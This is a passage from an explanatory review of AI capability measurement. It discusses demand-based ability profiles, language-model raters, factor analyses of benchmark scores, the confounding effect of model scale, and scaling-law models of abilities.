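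There is little direct evidence about which rule fits AI models, but Zhou and colleagues provide some in their predictions from ability profiles. They converted the gap between each ability and demand into a chance of success, then combined the chances in three ways. The AUROC was 0.741 for an ordinary average, 0.738 for a geometric mean, which gives more influence to the lowest values, and 0.757 for a formula between the two. This slightly favours partial compensation, but the differences are small and the right rule may vary from task to task.

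### From 18 capabilities to eight

Prunty and colleagues began with their own list of 18 capabilities, including several kinds of memory. They assembled items from 22 existing benchmarks, and two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated each item's demands from 0 to 5. After the researchers removed items with invalid ratings, 19,535 items remained.

The two raters could not agree on attention or on prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out a plan. Their attention ratings were within one level of each other on 79% of the items, but the rank correlation was only 0.09, so they gave similar ratings without agreeing on which items needed more attention. Prunty and colleagues dropped both capabilities. Rank correlations for the other 16 ranged from 0.38 for mental simulation to 0.81 for theory of mind, with working memory near the bottom at 0.39.

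Many of the remaining demands varied together across items, so Prunty and colleagues merged capabilities whose ratings correlated at roughly 0.5 or more. This left eight dimensions. The table shows what each contains, the share of items that require it, and the average score of the six AI systems.

| Dimension | Capabilities it combines | Items requiring it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual memory | Not merged | 99% | 5.59 |
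| Social cognition | Theory of mind, empathy | 42% | 4.08 |
| Language | Not merged | 100% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | Working memory, flexibility, metacognition, pattern recognition | 100% | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | Not merged | 50% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulation | Planning, memory for skills, mental simulation, spatial reasoning | 94% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning, recognising what things are for | 92% | 1.22 |
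| Object permanence | Not merged | 36% | 0.29 |

Merging abilities into groups limits what the profile can show. A low score for information integration could come from poor working memory or poor metacognition, which would need different fixes. The groups also depend on the benchmarks. Planning and memory for skills are grouped together because the items in these benchmarks tend to need both, but an AI system might be good at one and bad at the other.

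### Recovering known profiles

Nobody knows the true abilities of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues first tested their method on 20 synthetic agents. They gave each agent a known profile, simulated its answers to every item, and checked whether the method could recover the profile from the answers.

With simple averaging, the correlation between true and recovered abilities averaged 0.79 across the eight dimensions and was only 0.61 for the worst one. With the soft minimum at a temperature of 1, the mean was 0.84 and the worst was 0.76. At a temperature of 2, the mean rose to 0.85 but the worst fell to 0.72. Because of that drop, Prunty and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.

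Prunty and colleagues used the same rule each time to simulate the answers and to recover the abilities. The results therefore show which rule makes abilities easiest to estimate if agents follow it, and the researchers acknowledge that real systems may not follow it. The synthetic agents' abilities were also easier to estimate because they varied independently, unlike those of most real models.

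In the simulations, when each agent had its own intercept, the method recovered the shape of the profiles well (a correlation of 0.92) but hardly recovered their overall height (0.12). This is because adding 1 to all of an agent's abilities and subtracting 1 from its intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. Giving all the agents the same intercept raised the correlation for height to 0.98.

With a shared intercept, a system's scores have meaning only relative to the other systems in the analysis, so adding a seventh system could shift the scores of the original six. ADeLe avoids this problem by estimating each model's abilities from its own results alone.

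### What the six profiles can support

The scores in the table range from 0.29 to 5.59, but the raw pass rates were much closer together. The systems passed 46% of the items that required object permanence, 65% of those that required social cognition, and between 56% and 59% for each of the other six dimensions. The raw rates are similar partly because most items count towards nearly every dimension. The larger gaps in the scores come from both the answers and the method's assumptions about how demands combine.

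Some scores also exceed the levels that the items tested. The average language score is 4.02, but 97% of the items required only level 1 or 2, and almost none required more than 3. Prunty and colleagues also do not assume that a level means the same thing on every scale, so the finding that these systems are better at language than at planning depends partly on how the scales define each level.

Comparing systems on the same dimension is safer. For planning and simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best system, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37. That gap is much larger than the typical uncertainty in a planning score, a standard deviation of about 0.19. Both models also led clearly on information integration and control.

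These profiles describe models without scaffolds. Prunty and colleagues point out that software that tracks unseen objects could make up for a lack of object permanence, and that good tools can do the same for other weaknesses. Few of their items test long plans or tool use, so the systems may differ more in those areas than the profiles show.

### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty and colleagues connected these profiles to work using the importance weights from their survey of employees. Each employee chose five main activities from a list of 18 that included checking, coding and building rapport, and imagined building a robot helper for each. The weights from employees at partner companies and from people recruited online were similar, with an average correlation of 0.80 for each activity.

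Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 activities, with Gemini 3 Flash second. In nearly every activity, the employees had given most weight to planning, factual memory, working memory, language and memory for skills, so the ranking changed little from one activity to another. The main exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini rose to third place. For most of the activities, a buyer choosing among the six systems would have made the same choice from a single overall score.

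That conclusion relies on the employees' ratings, which measure how important an ability is but not how much of it the work requires. Planning might be essential to a job that needs only simple plans, so a system with modest planning ability would be good enough. People may also overlook abilities they use without thinking, which might explain why few employees chose object permanence.

The suitability score also lets strong abilities compensate for weak ones more than the rule that produced the profiles does. It is a weighted average of the ability scores, so a system can make up for weak planning with strong language. Prunty and colleagues treat the amount of compensation as a choice for the user. When they varied it widely, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities.

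### When a language model rates the demands

Using a language model to rate the tests that language models take could be circular. If the rater misses what makes a question hard, it may rate the question's demand too low and then answer it incorrectly, which would distort its own profile. In the ADeLe study, GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models tested, and its performance was the most predictable of the 15. In Prunty and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems tested.

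Zhou and colleagues repeated their predictions with other models as raters. With DeepSeek-V3, the AUROC was 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost the same as with GPT-4o. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.80 and 0.71. GPT-4o was the most predictable model with both raters, so its predictability did not come from rating the tasks it was tested on.

They also checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail the items on which its ratings differed from those of the human raters. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, but ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied science. With about 50 items per scale, a correlation stronger than 0.28 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in 20. Five of the 18 were that strong, when chance would produce about one. GPT-4o's weaknesses may therefore affect its ratings on some scales, although in no consistent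 direction.

Prunty and colleagues argue that a rater only applies descriptions written by human experts, and they average the ratings of two models from different companies to reduce the influence of either one. A further check would be to estimate each profile twice, once with each rater's levels, and see whether Gemini 3 Flash does unusually well or badly under its own ratings.

Switching to a different language model as the rater does not correct errors that all language models share. Successful prediction also does not prove that a scale measures the ability it is named after. If a rater rated any question that looked long and complicated as demanding a lot of planning, its ratings would still predict failure, but a low planning score would not show that a model plans badly.

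The scales also describe what a task demands of people. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming. People rely on planning and memory for skills to program, while an AI system may succeed by matching patterns it has seen before. The system could then pass items with high planning demands and get a high planning score without much ability to plan.

### When every hard item needs everything

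Even perfect ratings cannot separate two abilities if every item demands them equally. Suppose three agents have these abilities, every item requires level 2 of both planning and memory, and a surplus in one ability offsets an equal shortfall in the other.

| Agent | Planning | Memory | Success when an item needs both | Success when it needs planning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 1 | 50% | 73% |
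| E | 1 | 3 | 50% | 27% |
| F | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

All three agents pass half of the items that require both abilities, and thousands more such items would not distinguish them. A few dozen items that require only planning would begin to separate them. Under the soft minimum, the original items would distinguish F from D and E, but not D from E.

Hard questions in real benchmarks also tend to be demanding in many ways at once, though the overlap is less extreme than in this example. In ADeLe, the demand for forming abstractions correlated above 0.8 with two other demands. Zhou and colleagues argue that the scales are still distinct, because someone could write an item that is high on one and low on the other. This supports keeping the scales separate as concepts, but a profile can only separate the abilities if the battery contains enough such items. Covering every combination of six levels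 on 19 scales would take 6¹⁹ items, or about 600 trillion.

The same problem affects the lowest scores in Prunty and colleagues' profiles. The estimates for planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence each correlated at 0.6 to 0.75 with the estimate for another ability. If one ability were higher than estimated, the other would probably have to be different too to explain the same answers. Each estimate had a small margin of error, but only assuming the soft minimum is the right rule.

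A tester could use a generator like CogniLoad's to add items with the missing combinations of demands to an existing battery, wherever two of them nearly always occur together.

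## What the correlations between benchmark scores show

Researchers can also look for separate abilities without rating any tasks, by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and checking which scores rise and fall together. They mainly use factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory. In AI models, it usually finds one general factor that nearly every benchmark depends on, and sometimes one or two weaker factors.

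### From correlations to components and factors

Suppose three benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.8. Researchers standardise the scores, so that each benchmark has a variance of 1 and the total variance is 3. They then look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance.

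In this case the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of the weighted sum is then a third of the total of all nine entries in the correlation matrix, which are three 1s (each benchmark with itself) and six 0.8s:

first eigenvalue = (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

The weighted sum is the first principal component. Its variance, the first eigenvalue, is 2.6, which is 87% of the total variance of 3. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.2 each. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, all three eigenvalues would be 1 and each component would account for a third of the variance.

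A principal component only summarises the scores. Factor analysis goes further and models where they come from:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is an unobserved dimension that several benchmarks share. The remainder is specific to one benchmark and includes measurement error. With one factor and standardised scores, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.63.

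If all three benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.8, each must have a loading of √0.8, or about 0.89, on the factor. The factor then explains 80% of the variance. The first component explains 87% because it also includes some of the remainders. Kearns points out that principal components have no error term, so a benchmark's quirks, such as an unusual answer format, become part of the estimate of ability.

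Published percentages can differ even more than this. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested 83 models on eight tasks in Danish. They report that the first principal component explains 75% of the variance and the first factor 93%. The factor's eigenvalue was 5.9, which is 74% of 8, the total variance of eight standardised scores. The 93% comes from dividing by the sum of the factors' eigenvalues instead, which appears to leave out the variance that the tasks do not share.

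### How many factors to keep

The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. In a small sample, however, even unrelated scores correlate by chance and produce some eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis allows for this by generating random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, then keeping only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random data.

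Both rules can miss a real distinction. Suppose two reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.8, two memory benchmarks also correlate at 0.8, and every correlation between a reasoning and a memory benchmark is 0.5. The eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first component accounts for 70% of the variance, and the Kaiser rule keeps only that one. Parallel analysis of these eigenvalues would usually do the same, because the second eigenvalue of four unrelated scores is around 1 or higher. Yet it takes two factors to reproduce these correlations. A version of parallel analysis that first removes the variance unique to each benchmark would find both, given scores from enough models.

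Two factors can also reproduce the same correlations with different sets of loadings. The table shows two sets that fit this example equally well.

| Benchmark | General factor | Contrast factor | Reasoning factor | Memory factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 1 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Reasoning 2 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Memory 1 | 0.81 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Memory 2 | 0.81 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.89 |

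The first pair describes models that are better or worse overall and lean towards either reasoning or memory. The second pair describes two abilities that correlate at 0.63. Moving from one description to the other is called rotation. Some rotation methods, such as varimax, keep the factors uncorrelated, while others, such as oblimin, let them correlate. The scores alone can't show which description is right, so the findings of a study that reports a general factor and one that reports several correlated abilities do not necessarily conflict.

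### Early studies, from before 2025

Two early studies, both of models that are now old, reached different answers. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which balances a factor model's fit against its simplicity, and rotated them with oblimin. They named the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. These factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

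The three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Its CFI, a common index of fit, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis found similar groups, but it used the same 29 models. The reasoning factor also depended heavily on two closely related models from OpenAI, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04.

The factors' names are also open to question. A cognitive scientist on the team had labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to test. A task of recognising toxic comments, labelled as comprehension, loaded at 0.83 on the reasoning factor, while two tasks labelled as deductive reasoning loaded at only 0.40 and 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the factor may mostly reflect complex inductive reasoning, and they acknowledge that interpreting factors is somewhat subjective. The analysis produces only the loadings,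 so a researcher has to decide what the tasks with high loadings have in common.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In the published version, they analysed March 2024 scores for 591 models on 12 tests, after removing thousands of near-duplicates. All the correlations were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical tests of human ability.

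Their approach was confirmatory, meaning they specified in advance which tests should belong to which factor. They expected a general factor above four abilities from CHC theory: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. This model failed because it gave two of the abilities negative leftover variances, and a variance can't be negative. Part of the problem was that HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense that they had classed as reasoning, correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests.

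Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model did not fit well either. Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and some also depend on a narrower one. The narrower factor combined knowledge with reading. They calculated the general factor's share by squaring each test's loading on it, adding the squares and dividing by the number of tests:

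share of variance = 7.87 / 12 = 65.6%

In people, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. Ilić and Gignac give two reasons why the figure for AI may be higher. Their tests had very little measurement error, partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The tests were also quite similar. None covered spatial ability, and nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions.

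### One factor in 156 models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) reported a similar result for newer models and harder benchmarks. Parallel analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond.

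The general factor explains 89% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores (its loading of 0.943, squared) but only 59% in Humanity's Last Exam scores. The remaining 41% could reflect specific abilities, measurement error or both, and separating them would take more than one score per model on each benchmark.

Haznitrama and colleagues argue that many current benchmarks measure the same thing, and they offer three tests adapted from neuropsychology as an alternative. They call the set NeuroCognition:

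- Raven's matrices test abstract reasoning. The model has to complete a grid of patterns.
- The spatial working memory test asks the model to find hidden tokens without reopening boxes unnecessarily. The model sees a record of its earlier moves, so the test measures how well it uses that information rather than whether it can retain it.
- The Wisconsin card-sorting test measures flexibility. It resembles the card-sorting task in *A Definition of AGI*, and the hidden rule changes several times.

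They ran these tests on ten models. The overall NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks (the ten above and one with images), so on the whole the new tests ranked models much as the old ones did. The exception was the image version of Raven's matrices, which correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 49% of these puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28%.

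That result might reflect an ability that standard benchmarks miss, but ten models are too few to be sure: the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that the image puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual reasoning. Only six models had scores on both, and much of the correlation comes from one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI 2 while none of the others exceeded 10%.

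### General capability and "Claudiness"

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, applied principal component analysis to the data behind its overall capability index to see what remains after the general dimension. The first component explained about half the variance, and its largest benchmark weights were all positive. A second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

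The second component contrasts agentic tasks with vision and mathematics. The table shows the benchmarks with the largest weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
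| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

A high score on the second component means that a model is better at agentic tasks, relative to its mathematics and vision, than its overall level would suggest. Principal components have to be uncorrelated, so when the first has only positive weights, the second must have both positive and negative ones. The minus signs therefore don't mean that getting better at agentic tasks makes a model worse at mathematics. Missing data may exaggerate the pattern, because Epoch AI filled the gaps with the scores of the most similar models, which could make models from one company look more alike than they are.

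Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also examined the correlations left after removing the general dimension, using 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance (eigenvalue 4.50). After Krakauer removed it, competition mathematics (MATH) still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond, at 0.59, and school arithmetic (GSM8K) with programming (HumanEval), at 0.53. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24.

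Most of these negative correlations follow from how the leftover scores are calculated, though Krakauer takes them as a sign of specialisation that the general factor hides. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so once it is removed, each model's five leftover scores add up to roughly zero. If one is above zero, the others must on average be below it. Five leftover scores with equal variance that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The two positive pairs are therefore more informative than the number of negative ones, although they describe only the last 10% of the variance in a small sample.

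### What a general factor could be

A general factor could have several causes, and Epoch AI describes two. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve them all together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Model size is another possible cause.

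Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. Spearman took the general factor to be a real mental capacity. Krakauer contrasts this with Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling theory, in which each test draws on many small processes and two tests correlate because they share some of them. Under Thomson's theory, the general factor is a useful summary of the scores but does not cause them.

How reliable the correlation is depends on its cause. If one ability contributes to both reasoning and memory, a strong reasoning score should remain a good guide to memory in future agents. If the two correlate only because developers work on both, the correlation could disappear as soon as one company stops working on memory. Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores still follow the general factor on an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for. However, it is hard to tell what is unusual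 for a model when its training data are secret.

### Why the number of factors changes

A factor can appear only if the benchmarks include several tests of the ability behind it. A researcher with ten mathematics tests and one memory test can't find a memory factor, even if memory is a distinct ability. Holm and colleagues compared their Danish results with four other sets of benchmark scores, as of January 2025, and got answers that varied with the set and the rule they used.

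| Set of scores | Models | Tests | Factors, Kaiser rule | Factors, parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danoliterate (Danish) | 83 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, all languages | 199 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite (English) | 90 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenLLM (English) | 2,859 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The second factor in the OpenLLM scores explained only a reported 3% of the variance, yet parallel analysis kept it. With nearly 3,000 models, chance correlations are tiny, so even a weak factor can be distinguished from chance. Statistical significance alone does not justify giving a factor its own score in a profile.

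The correlations also depend on which models are included. Suppose every score is the sum of a general ability with a variance of 4 and a benchmark-specific part with a variance of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, and the first component of three benchmarks accounts for 87% of the variance. If a researcher studies only the leading models, and their general ability has a variance of 1 while the specific parts vary as much as before, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first component's share to 67%. The models then seem more specialised even though the benchmarks are the same.

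Something like this may have happened in Krakauer's comparison of different periods. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. Krakauer interprets the decline as growing specialisation, but acknowledges that the samples are too small to confirm it. The last figure is very weak evidence because the scores of four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component would be large even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

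### How much of this evidence concerns agents

Most of the evidence for a general factor comes from models answering questions. All 12 of Ilić and Gignac's tests consist of questions with a correct answer, and HELM covers tasks such as summarising an article or classifying a comment. The model doesn't use tools over many steps in any of them. Krakauer's data include SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on real software problems, but only 21% of the models had a score on it, and the main analysis used five other benchmarks.

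Two of Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line, had a loading of 0.83 on the general factor, and τ-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer, had a loading of 0.82. Models that answer difficult questions well therefore tend to do well as agents too. Still, the general factor leaves about 30% of the variance in Terminal-Bench scores and 33% in τ-bench scores unexplained, and some of that could come from an ability that only agents need.

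Two agent benchmarks are too few to settle whether such benchmarks share anything besides the general factor. If the two shared only that factor, their scores would correlate at 0.68, the product of their loadings on it. A higher correlation would suggest that they share something else, but one correlation is not enough to estimate each benchmark's loading on that second factor. Three agent benchmarks would provide three correlations, just enough to estimate three loadings, and a fourth would make it possible to check the result.

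Epoch AI's data contain more agent benchmarks, and these stand out in the second component. This is the best sign so far that agentic ability differs somewhat from general capability, but it does not separate agentic ability into parts such as planning and memory. None of the ten benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' factor analysis tests parallel work or memory across sessions, so their general factor can't show whether those abilities follow the same pattern. To find out, researchers would need to run many models on several tests of each ability, preferably with the same scaffold throughout.

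## Separating specific abilities from overall scale

Abilities that work separately can still produce a general factor if something else improves all of them at once. In AI, that is mostly scale, meaning the size of a model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Larger and newer models do better at almost everything. To find out what the scores measure besides scale, researchers either include scale in their statistical models or estimate each AI model's overall level and study the differences that remain.

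### How scale makes unrelated scores correlate

Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated abilities, and scale improves both:

score = 2 × scale + noise

Scale is standardised to a variance of 1, and each benchmark has its own independent noise, also with a variance of 1. This noise can include a specific ability, such as a good memory, as long as that ability is unrelated to scale and to the other benchmark. Scale contributes 4 of each score's total variance of 5, so the two scores correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, just as they did earlier when a general ability contributed the same share. A factor analysis of ten such benchmarks would find one strong factor, which would be scale.

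The partial correlation estimates how two scores relate among models of equal scale:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ × r₂) / √((1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with scale. In this example r₁ and r₂ are both 2/√5, or 0.894, and their product is 0.8, the same as r₁₂. The partial correlation is therefore zero, so the two benchmarks have nothing in common besides scale. If the scores had correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.9, the partial correlation would have been 0.5, and the benchmarks would have had something else in common.

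Similarly, children's vocabulary and running speed both improve with age, so they correlate across a whole school, but they may be unrelated among children of the same age.

This correction needs a good measure of scale, but researchers often have only the parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 15 times as much computation as training it on one trillion, but the parameter count is the same. If the parameter count correlates at only 0.8 with the scale variable in the example, each score correlates at 0.72 with the parameter count, and the partial correlation is 0.59 instead of zero. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the two benchmarks share an ability.

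The correction can also remove too much. More training might improve a single real ability that both benchmarks depend on. Comparing only models of equal scale would then hide most of the variation in that ability, and the correlation would fall just as it would if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities. A fall in the correlation therefore shows that scale is involved, but not whether it improves one shared ability or several unrelated ones.

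A simpler precaution is to compare only similar models. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) includes only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, to reduce the effect of size on its rankings. Release dates matter too. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. It warns that correlations tend to be stronger for benchmarks whose results cover a wide range of model release dates. One benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

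### Related models and the parts of one agent

Most statistical methods treat each model as an independent case, but many models are modified copies of others, often made by fine-tuning an open base model (giving it a little extra training for some purpose). A hundred fine-tuned versions of four base models may provide little more information about how abilities vary than four independent models would.

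Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, dealt with this by analysing the versions of each base model separately. They used scores on six benchmarks for models built on four base models from Meta and Alibaba. Three linked factors described the scores well: general reasoning, following instructions and advanced mathematics. When they added two smaller base models, the second and third factors stayed the same, but the first, which was the main factor, became a contrast between general reasoning and following instructions.

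Even with independent models, differences between agents may not reveal the parts within one agent. If every agent in a sample uses the same memory software, and it works equally well in all of them, memory causes no differences in their scores. Factor analysis then cannot find a memory factor, even though each agent would fail without that software. Conversely, two agents with the same internal design could differ in mathematics and programming only because their developers chose different training data, and those differences could produce two factors.

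Zhou and colleagues score each model's abilities independently of other models, but a separate score for logic still doesn't prove that a separate part of the model handles logic.

### Observational scaling laws

AI developers have long used scaling laws, equations that predict a model's error from its size or the amount of computation used to train it. Each law usually describes one family of models, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. *Sloth* (2024) notes that a single law typically fails across families, because models trained with similar amounts of computation can perform very differently.

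Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed that all families share a few abilities and differ in how efficiently they turn computation into those abilities. They used two equations:

abilities = θ × log(computation) + ν

log-odds of error on a new task = β · abilities + α

Each family has its own θ and ν, and each task has its own β and α. If two families both have a θ of 1, with logarithms to base 10, but one has a ν 0.5 higher, that family reaches any given level of ability with about a third of the computation the other needs, because 10^0.5 is about 3.2.

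Ruan and colleagues estimated the abilities from the principal components of scores on common benchmarks, rather than from computation, for 77 base models in 21 families. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three explained about 97% of the variance. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9.

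Ruan and colleagues used these components, with data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on two collections of harder, agent tasks. They found that programming ability mattered most. All these models are now old, but the result shows that ordinary question-and-answer scores can contain much of the information in an agent benchmark.

The equations also show why it is hard to separate abilities with such data. The second and third components also generally rose with computation. If the first equation held exactly, all the models in a family would lie along a single line, and one ability would be enough to calculate the others. Only differences between families could then show that the abilities are distinct, so for this purpose the sample is closer to 21 cases than to 77.

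Some differences between model families may arise because a developer happened to train its models on questions similar to those in a benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed this advantage by fine-tuning 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, using the same training questions for every model. Two benchmarks ranked a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before this fine-tuning and about 88% afterwards. The first principal component of the new scores explained 86% of the variance, and 93% within one family.

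Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark data may reflect exposure to particular tasks. That would weaken the case for separate abilities, but their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference, so scale was bound to dominate the results. The benchmarks were also mostly multiple-choice questions. And a buyer who won't train a model further needs to know what it can already do.

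### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns, in a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, combined scaling laws with factor analysis. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out model size, and the principal components in observational scaling laws leave out measurement error. The structured capabilities model includes both:

ability = w × log(parameters) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × abilities + error

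Each ability has its own weight w, so size can improve some abilities more than others. Two models of the same size can still differ in ability because of the remainder.

The transformation allows for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between ability and score:

transformed score = log((score − c) / (1 − score))

Here c is the score expected from guessing. The full equation also has a slope and a difficulty for each test, which rescale and shift the result. The transformation makes small differences near the guessing level count for much more. On questions with four options, where c is 0.25, a rise from 0.26 to 0.30 adds 1.66 to the transformed score, while a rise from 0.60 to 0.64 adds 0.21.

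The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on Hugging Face that closed in March 2025. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection whose tasks include detecting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict. Parameter count explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in individual tests. As in the example of the noisy measure of scale, the remaining correlation could reflect a shared ability, or differences in training data and methods that parameter count doesn't measure.

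Kearns then compared statistical models with five factors each. The table shows how the largest factors divided the variance that the tests share.

| Scores | Includes model size | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The table does not support Kearns's conclusion that adding size shows the dominant factor is an illusion, a stand-in for scale. The dominant factor had already split when Kearns transformed the scores, and adding size hardly changed the result. The three largest factors in the full model also still depend on size, which explains 38%, 55% and 42% of their variance.

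The transformation could have separated real abilities that the raw scores mixed together, or it could have magnified noise. Most of the tests have 250 questions, so a score of 0.26 has a standard error of about 0.03, and a rise from 0.26 to 0.30 may well be due to chance.

The evidence on fit is mixed too. Among the models of transformed scores, including size improved the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). But the CFI, which measures fit directly, fell slightly from 0.984 to 0.978. Setting all the size weights to zero turns the structured model into ordinary factor analysis, so the lower AIC mainly shows that size helps predict the factors, which was already clear from scaling laws.

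As a stricter check, Kearns left out each of the 19 tests in turn and estimated the abilities from the other 18. A regression fitted to the lower-scoring 80% of models then predicted the scores of the top 20% on the omitted test.

| Prediction based on | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Parameter count only | 3.56 |

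Both sets of estimated abilities predicted much better than parameter count, so the scores contain a good deal of information that size does not. The difference between the two sets was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The structured model predicted better on 12 of the 19 tests, and it would do so on at least that many about 18% of the time if each test were a coin toss. About 70% of its advantage came from a single test of working out when someone could have been somewhere. Without that test, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

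Kearns interprets the three main factors as simple counting and parsing, meaning and common sense, and multi-step reasoning. Each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so they may partly reflect the difficulty of the tests rather than three kinds of ability. Kearns also acknowledges that the study is exploratory and cannot establish what causes the scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

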